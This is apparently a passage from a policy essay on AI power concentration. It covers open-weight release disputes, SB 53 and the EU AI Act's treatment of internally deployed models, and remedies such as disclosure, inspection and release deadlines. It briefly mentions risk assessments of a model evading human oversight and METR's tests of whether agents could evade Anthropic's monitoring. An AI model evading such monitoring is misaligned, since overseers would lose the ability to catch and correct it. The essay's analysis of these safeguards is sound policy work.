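He made this promise during a dispute about open-weight models. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and some American officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models. News Anyway reported that by the first Friday evening, 32 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had signed an industry letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights. It also reported that Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. Altman spoke in similar terms in *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026), a 25 July episode of the Relentless podcast. He said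 the choice was between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that trading liberty for safety had always been a net loss in the long run.

This position also suited OpenAI commercially, since its main rival had become known for withholding models. But Altman had already taken it in February, when he said at a summit in New Delhi that OpenAI would accept some downsides of wide access "rather than try to hold on all the power for ourselves", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration at India AI Impact Summit*.

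The promise covers whether people will get the best models, but not when. On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman told Axios (2026) that the company had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". OpenAI had started using one of them on the Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. So far it has released its flagship models within weeks or a few months.

"Everyone's hands" also means access through OpenAI's own servers. The company has published the weights of some models, including gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. But customers can use its flagship models only on OpenAI's terms, and the company can change those terms or cut people off. It also keeps the versions without safeguards for itself. Access through its servers narrows the gap in ability between the company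 and the public, but the company still decides who can use the models and for what.

### The dilemma between concentration and spread

Wide release also harms people. Khaama Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Justify Accepting Some Risks* reports that Altman accepts AI can contribute to hacking and fraud, but told Politico that the benefits outweigh some bad consequences. The people harmed, such as patients of a hacked hospital or pensioners who lose their savings, mostly have no say in that trade-off. A company that holds back a dangerous model protects these people, but it also becomes one of the few organisations that can use the model.

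Amodei thinks the danger of powerful actors seizing more power is probably much more worrying than that of individuals or small groups causing mass destruction. Someone who agrees, and who fears AI companies as much as governments, has reason to favour wider access. Amodei's company held Mythos Preview back from general sale, which is consistent with his view if he thinks the most dangerous powerful actors are governments like China's, which would also gain from an open release.

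How long access should be restricted may depend on the ability, because time reduces some dangers more than others. In cybersecurity, a delay lets defenders repair flaws before attackers get the model. If they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, about half are left after three months, a quarter after six and 7 per cent after a year. The first three months of delay therefore do far more good than the last three, while every month extends the company's exclusive control. This favours a short but meaningful delay. Biological weapons allow no similar repair, since a population can't quickly make itself immune to a pathogen nobody has designed yet. A company also gains little ordinary power from being the only one that can give detailed help with a pathogen, so restricting this ability for a long time does less harm.

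Help with AI research directly harms few people, but a developer that keeps this ability to itself could widen its lead in everything else. If concentration of power is the main worry, developers should release this ability first. Anthropic instead restricts part of it in Fable 5, because Anthropic worries more about less careful developers catching up.

### What California and the EU require for internal models

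California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Large frontier developers have to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They have to review these assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and say whether the incident involved internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks when they report concerns, and requires an anonymous reporting channel.

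Kwon and Casper find several gaps. SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so a company can argue that its use is still testing. It defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish the reports that accompany a new model if it keeps the model internal. The state receives summaries rather than test results, and the law sets up no independent way to check them. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and makes them register with the state, but it doesn't protect whistleblowers. Regulators can use the register to see which companies to watch, but it doesn't list the models those companies are running.

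A more basic limit is that SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A company that quietly used its best model to influence legislators or outmanoeuvre a regulator would probably not have to report it.

It is still unsettled whether the EU AI Act covers internal models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act applies to AI systems that a company supplies for its "own use in the Union", which seems to cover internal tools. It applies to general-purpose models once a company places them on the market, and it is not obvious that a model kept inside the company meets that condition. However, under a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), a model counts as on the market once its developer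 builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal models are part of such a system, because they need tools and access to the company's computers.

The same recital exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses one model to build the next could claim this exemption. A regulator could reply that the next model is the company's product.

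The Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled laboratory conditions more leniently than work to develop a product or improve its manufacture. On this reading, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, while a frontier model that speeds up the company's product research would not. If the courts agree, the Act covers much of the internal use that matters for a company's lead. But a developer could still keep the model and its results away from its European staff, and then argue that it had used neither in the EU.

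Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents. The code lists harmful manipulation among those risks, so it comes closer than SB 53 to addressing the use of AI to gain power. But it requires detailed model reports only when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a purely internal model, European regulators mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, and hear about the model again if something goes wrong.

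### Remedies and their weak points

Charnock and colleagues propose filling these gaps with more specific reports. Developers would disclose how their internal models score on tests of AI research, what share of internal computing goes to those models, and how long agents work without human direction. They would also disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and which uses the company forbids. These last facts matter most for concentrated power, since a model that 2,000 people can use is much harder to abuse in secret than one that only five executives can use. Companies object that reports could reveal trade secrets, and that news of a shift towards internal use could push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public could get summaries, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and trusted auditors get the details. Regulators would still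 have to trust that the reports were accurate.

Outside assessors could check the reports. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, but it could refuse METR's requests and remove findings from the published version. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors at power plants, where they have direct access to monitoring data. A company would find it harder to turn away inspectors with legal powers, though these inspectors would become targets for spies and might grow too close to the people they inspect. METR's staff have tested whether agents could evade Anthropic's monitoring. Assessors concerned with concentrated power would also have to ask what the chief executive had been using the agents for.

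Rules on internal use address this directly. Stix and colleagues want companies to specify who may use their strongest models and for what, with access tiered by need. They also want each company to have a team that monitors use daily and a board that oversees larger decisions. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. He argues that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, probably isn't enough. But the people most able to abuse a model also run the company, appoint its oversight board and can rewrite its promises. Rules would bind them better if the law required them and someone outside the company kept the usage logs.

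Governments and vetted researchers could also have access to models that companies are still using only internally. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies share information about these models in return for energy and better security from the state. Outsiders who can use a model know what it can do and can prepare defences. But if the executive branch is the only outsider with access, this arrangement helps create the kind of partnership between a company and a government that could be most dangerous. Forethought's proposal to share access with several independent parties is safer in this respect. Courts, legislatures, universities and allied governments could all have access, although each additional party gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

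A legal duty to release each model within a set time would limit exclusive access more firmly. Under a limit of 90 days from widespread internal use, Anthropic would have had to release Mythos Preview by 25 May 2026, about two weeks before it put Fable 5 on sale. The limit would not affect most models, since internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, according to an early 2026 METR estimate that Pistillo cites. It would mainly affect models that companies had unusual reasons to hold back, and some of those reasons would be good. If the law made an exception for dangerous models, companies would seek it for the models that gave them the most power.

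The starting date would also cause disputes, because developers don't always work with discrete versions internally. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that companies retrain continually, connect to other systems and split into variants. A company could claim that last month's improvements had produced a new model and restart the 90 days. Requiring companies to let several independent institutions use whatever the company's own researchers were using would avoid this problem, because it wouldn't depend on identifying a version.

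Antitrust cases and rules on the pace of development could also shorten a lead, but a government might prefer to run the frontier project itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models at highly secure sites. Belfield expects the cost of training to put the frontier out of reach of all but the richest companies and states, and thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow, and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

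Absorbing these competitors would remove the limits they now place on each other's power. The partnership would have exclusive access to the best models and the backing of several states, the combination described as dangerous in the argument about coups. Having to agree with allies would restrain the United States, but only as long as it needed them. Belfield's plan also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, which lets governments find and control the places where they can be trained. He accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has since written that better algorithms drove most of the recent growth in ability, so a company outside the partnership might reach the frontier with fewer chips than governments were watching for.
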